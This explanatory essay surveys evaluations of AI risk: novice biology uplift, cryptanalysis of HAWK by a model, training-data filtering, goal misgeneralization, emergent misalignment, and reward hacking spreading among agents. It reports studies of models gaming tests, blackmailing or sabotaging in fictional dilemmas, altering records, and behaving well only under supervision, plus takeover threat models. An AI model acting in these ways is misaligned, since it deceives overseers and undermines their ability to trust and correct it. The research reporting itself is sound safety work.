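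Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with results from experts, novices with models also scored higher than experts without them. The table shows two of the three:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models |
|---|---|---|---|
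| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Each question in these tests lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to mark all the correct ones and no others. Guessing would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and fewer of the longer ones. The internet-only novices therefore did little better than guessing in virology, which confirms that searching helped them little.

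The comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. Experts also outscored the novices on the fourth test, in molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

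On one of the longer tasks, all the novices who attempted it received the key published paper, and those with models scored no better (53.4%) than those without (58.2%). Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper removed the need to find the right literature. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from models supplying published knowledge that was new only to the user. The evidence is weak because some models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

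Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that together model a virology workflow. They had goals and equipment but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

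Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks afterwards and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have hindered people slightly, helped them a lot, or had an effect somewhere in between. People with models did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of people with models than without reached that step.

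The benefits of using models varied between tasks in a way that fits the difference between recall and transfer. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a standard procedure. In that task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and the group with models finished about six days earlier. In a cloning task, models had to analyse particular DNA sequences and recommend materials, and they often made mistakes. Both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. But the tasks also differed in length and in the manual skill they needed, so unfamiliarity may not be the main reason the benefits varied.

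Together, the two studies suggest that models in 2025 helped novices much more with written problems than with laboratory work. The laboratory result may be out of date, because developers have released several generations of models since then.

Developers have tightened safeguards without waiting for proof that novices can finish the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for the model. Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5 and its Mythos models as having reached its threshold for non-novel weapons.

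### Tests of new design

For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by having teams use the model on unfamiliar design problems and experts grade the results. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, so if the teams used the full 16 hours, the model made them about 7.5 times as fast.

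The designs were produced quickly, but no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but bad at judging which details mattered and how new an idea was. For example, it overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It had decided the same about Mythos 5 in June, calling that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

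The low feasibility scores support the decision, but they come from teams that had about two working days. A well-funded group could spend a year improving a design and consult people who would notice the model's errors of judgment. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden improvement in advance.

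### Known and unknown flaws in software

Security testers can use real flaws because they can run an attack on an isolated computer without harming anyone. In the easier kind of test, they give a model an old version of a program and a description of a flaw that the developers have since fixed. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The testers can check the answer automatically, because the input should crash the old version but not the repaired one.

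As with SWE-bench Verified, a model can score well by remembering the published fix. That score still matters for safety, because many organizations are slow to install updates and remain vulnerable to published attacks. But it doesn't show whether the model could find an unreported flaw.

Developers test that by having a model search current software for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited programming errors in almost every program it tried, including major encryption libraries. Even if an error was new to the world, the model could find it by looking for familiar kinds of mistakes in new places.

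A flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method is present even in a perfectly written program. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found such a flaw in HAWK.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team, including Leiden researchers, designed HAWK to resist attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

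HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two descriptions can refer to the same grid rotated differently, and finding the rotation that matches them is very hard. A known symmetry of the grid can make the search easier. For instance, a flat square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so there are fewer possible rotations to check.

Earlier researchers had proved that a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether anyone could. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the private key.

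The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected number of steps from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and short keys were part of its appeal.

The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside users. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

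The result counts as new to the world because it beat every published attack on a scheme that specialists had been trying to break. But much of the background was familiar, including the proof that a symmetry would help, and the model began with an extensive review of the literature. In that respect the discovery resembles the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

Anyone can check the attack by running it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. No one had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no one and protected future users.

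In the same announcement, Anthropic described a faster attack on AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type, when it is weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still needs far too much computation to use. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

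### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by leaving documents about them out of its training data. The same method can test the effects of novelty. If a researcher trains two models in the same way, except that one never sees documents on a chosen topic, any difference between them comes from how familiar the topic is.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some flagged documents to a small language model, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

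The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about threat-related biology, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, possibly because the options contained clues.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still largely resisted relearning it. Most earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles was enough to disable circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

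The protection failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary, even though they had not learned the facts it contained. The test doesn't show that the models could act as experts, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read the summary.

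Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous text in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood further training and a helpful prompt used together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the missing information with a search tool, its user could have found it too, which limits the uplift. Zhang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since novices with full internet access did little better than guessing on virology questions. A model that can find and interpret the right papers could help such people even if it initially lacked knowledge of the subject. Neither study tested whether a filtered model could help novices in this way.

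### Inferring a withheld fact

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave hints about it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements that gave the distance and direction of Paris from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, but referred to Paris only by an invented name, "City 50337".

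One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, but several distances together fix its position. After this training, the researchers asked the models to identify City 50337 and four other disguised cities. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also picked the right local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, with an average probability of 57%. They did this without writing out any reasoning, so a person monitoring their output would not have seen the inference.

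Putting up to 200 of the statements in the prompt did not work nearly as well, which suggests that the models had made the connection during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

The city task is easier than recovering a deleted fact, because the models already knew Paris and only had to match a new name to it. In tasks closer to the real problem, GPT-3.5 could state simple rules such as "add 883" from examples of inputs and outputs alone, but it failed on several more complicated ones. The extra training data also consisted entirely of hints, whereas hints left after a developer's filtering would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from such hints.

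### How long does ignorance protect?

A dangerous project usually depends on many facts, so a model that can infer some of them may still be of little use. Suppose a filter removes ten essential facts, and the model can infer each one independently with probability $p$. Its chance of recovering all ten is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of inferring one fact | Chance of inferring all ten |
|---|---|
| 56% | 0.3% |
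| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model inferred missing facts only at the rate seen in the city experiment, keeping those facts out of its training data would protect very well. But the protection disappears quickly once a model can infer most single facts, so a filter that worked for one generation of models could fail for the next, even if the developer removed exactly the same documents. Real facts are not independent, and a user who can test each one separately doesn't need the model to get them all right at the first attempt.

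O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

Skill at breaking into computers is probably closer to a general ability, because it relies on understanding programs. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity and says that any such skill probably comes from "general capability gains". If that is right, deleting descriptions of attacks from the training data would remove some known methods but leave most of the skill. A developer could remove much more of it by also leaving out programming, but few customers would want the resulting model.

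Anthropic relies on controlling access to its most capable models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos. These safeguards can work even when a model knows or can infer something dangerous, but they fail if someone steals the model or finds a way around them. A lack of dangerous knowledge is most valuable in models that anyone can download, because their developers can't control how people use them.

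### Why a low score is not enough

Poor performance on unfamiliar tasks does not show that a model is safe. For known threats, recall can be enough to make a model dangerous. Even for new threats, a low score may only mean that the tester didn't bring out what the model could do.

In its first runs looking for an attack on AES, for example, Mythos Preview found nothing and concluded that there was nothing easy to find, because so many experts had already studied the method. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. The researcher instead told the model that it needed a good amount of prompting, and the model rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. It found an attack after a few more messages, none of which contained cryptography.

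Testers can also overlook the help a user could give the model. The filtered models seemed to lack the relevant knowledge until someone put a paper's summary in the prompt, and an expert could supply missing facts in the same way. A tester who wants to rule out a danger therefore has to give the model the documents, tools and expert partners that a serious attacker would have.

A low success rate gives less protection when an attacker can easily recognize a success, so the same low score is more reassuring in biology than in cryptography. If only one in twenty projects like the attack on HAWK worked, each success would cost about $2 million, which many governments could afford. The failures would cause little trouble, because the attacker can easily check whether an attack has recovered the key. A new biological design is harder to judge because a team has to test it in the laboratory, and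 the team would waste most of that work if the model were wrong nineteen times out of twenty.

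## Unfamiliar situations and loss of control

Weapons thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help. An AI system that acts on its own could also cause harm that nobody asked for, and this danger depends heavily on how well the system handles unfamiliar situations.

Suppose a warehouse robot has 50 routines and stops when none of them fits. A tester can run all 50 and learn most of what the robot will ever do, although it could still cause an accident by running a routine in the wrong place. If another robot can combine the same routines into its own plans, a tester can't try them all, because there are $50^5$, or 312.5 million, possible plans of five steps alone.

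*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI systems that could carry out large scientific projects, such as curing cancer. Nobody can predict all the obstacles in such a project, so a system can't have memorized a way around each one. It has to keep track of the outcome it is working towards and find a new strategy whenever it meets an obstacle. The same ability can let it get around simple rules. For example, a system that must not make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

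Barnett and Gillen conclude that if developers build systems this capable with current methods, the systems will by default pursue unintended goals, with catastrophic results. Their argument about obstacles is more convincing than this conclusion, because a system that invents its own strategies could still have good goals and respect limits. That depends on how well training controls what a system does in new situations, which researchers can partly test.

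Models' lack of capability is also becoming a weaker safeguard. In 2024 Barnett and Gillen wrote that language models often broke down when they met novel obstacles, but models have since worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A developer may at first argue that its model isn't capable of this. As that gets harder to show, Anthropic expects the case for safety to need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

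### Situations that nobody can stage

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, compares developers to King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave them his kingdom. Developers test a system while they can still change it or shut it down. If many systems later work throughout the economy with little supervision, they may get a real opportunity to take control from people. Good behaviour in the tests may not predict what the systems would do then, and nobody can test that cleanly.

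Karnofsky is especially concerned about systems that can tell whether people are in charge and behave well only while people are. But a system could also behave well in every test without pretending, and then behave differently because the new situation is unlike anything in its training.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that the problem would be much easier if developers could make a system follow instructions in safe situations and prevent it from faking good behaviour there. The essay acknowledges that the methods for preventing faking could easily fail. Even if they work, developers would still need to know how honest good behaviour carries over to new situations, which researchers can study in harmless settings.

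### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

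Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system keeps its skill in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers intended. To test whether their agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time.

This failure could look like partial success if judged by the score alone. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

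The training levels had many different layouts, so the agent had to learn general skills, but the coin's position never varied, so moving right earned as much reward as looking for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies are easy once a developer knows which detail to vary, but in a more complicated setting, the detail that matters may be one that nobody has thought of.

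An agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations can follow a consistent pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, where training had not settled which object it should choose. A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

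Most of Brown and Young's agents had trained on one goal and then another, and features of the earlier goal still influenced their choices. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history. That is encouraging, but the agents were small networks in simple mazes, and a language model's training is far longer and more varied.

### Why skill makes bad conduct worse

A system that loses its skill in a new setting can cause accidents, but it can't carry out a complicated plan. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can use that skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

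Suppose a system aims at the wrong outcome in 2% of unfamiliar tasks. If it achieves what it aims at 5% of the time, it brings about the wrong outcome in 0.1% of those tasks. If its success rate rises to 90% and it aims at the wrong outcome just as often, that figure rises 18-fold, to 1.8%. A developer that makes a system more capable in unfamiliar situations therefore also has to make it aim at the wrong outcome less often there to keep the risk constant.

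### Narrow training with broad effects

Conduct learned on one task can carry over to new ones, but not always in the way developers intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

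Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to use in teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, not just from the code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects.

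The effect was stronger when the test questions looked like the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide the problem until the prompt contains something like a code template, so a model can pass an ordinary test and still misbehave in other contexts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers.

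These experiments are good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior on very different tasks. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because the bad answers were scattered and didn't serve any consistent goal.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behavior can also change during use, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

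| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team's empty record and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (and nearly always rejected it) | 34% |

Testing agents alone would have been a very poor guide to how the same model behaved in a team. Part of the increase may come from skill, because the teammate's cheat showed the agents a working method. But approval also mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code in the record was the same.

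The evidence that cheating carries over to new problems is mixed. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to another problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

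Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and planted the first cheat. Cheating can also start without being planted. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind case in which a trick for fooling the grader spread through a group of research agents. But models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

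### Can good values carry over as well?

Broader generalization might make systems safer. *Sharp left turn discourse* summarizes the argument that a system robustly motivated to be helpful or harmless can use that motivation to decide what to do in situations its developers never imagined. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* objects that training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over more than it helps human values. One reason may be that mistakes of skill, such as a bad calculation, make plans fail and so get corrected, while a plan with a bad aim can still succeed.

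The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples.

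A set of ordinary conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the set of dilemmas worked equally well. In these conversations, the user faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice, so the model itself never had to act. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found in benchmark scores.

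In another experiment, Anthropic taught each model one of two written descriptions of values, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. The models developed different preferences about art and transport, consistent with the descriptions they had learned. As in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong one of two goals that fitted the training rewards, the cheese examples fitted both sets of values. In this experiment, however, Anthropic could influence which set the model learned.

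Researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar effect in a small model. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only one safety subject, either harassment or illegal acts. The model then behaved better on other safety subjects, including ones they had removed from the training examples. They tried four ethical outlooks, and the one that did best after broad training did not always carry over best from narrow training.

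Safety training can also make harmful actions more common. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models trained to follow rules took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of agent tests, compared with 2.4% for the model they started from. A model whose training grounded its rules in values did so in 3.7%, not clearly worse than the starting model. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that reasons matter more than examples of correct behaviour.

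Good conduct can carry over to tests that look quite different from the training, but it is much less clear that it would hold when the stakes are real. After making progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated settings and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

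### What a test would have to measure

A skilled agent can still behave badly, so a test for this danger has to measure both skill and conduct. *No More, No Less* (2026) measured how many computer tasks agents could solve and, in a companion test, how well they used relevant hints and ignored unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the tasks but scored 23% on the companion test, because it often followed the unrelated instructions as well as the relevant hints. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% of the tasks and scored 72% on the companion test.

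Measuring capability and danger on the same tasks prevents testers from mistaking inability for restraint. Suppose a tester gives two systems 100 unfamiliar tasks, each with a forbidden shortcut. The tester also runs a version of each task that permits the shortcut, to see how often each system can find it.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task properly | 5 | 80 |
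| Takes the forbidden shortcut | 1 | 10 |
| Can find the shortcut when allowed | 2 | 90 |

The weaker system broke the rule only once, but it could find the shortcut in just two tasks. That is too little evidence to judge its conduct, and a developer who made it more skilled could not assume it would still break the rule in 1% of tasks. The stronger system took about one in nine of the shortcuts it could find.

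Both the tasks and the temptations have to be new to the system, since practice on similar dilemmas can lower the score without improving conduct elsewhere. Testers should also separate things that always occurred together in training, like the coin and the end of the level. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends judging systems on new examples and by measures that training did not use. The system also has to act, not just describe what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which standard safety training fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in conversation but not in agent tasks.

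A system that breaks no rules in 300 independent test situations could still break rules in as many as 1% of such situations, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the test, which can't include a real opportunity to take control from people.
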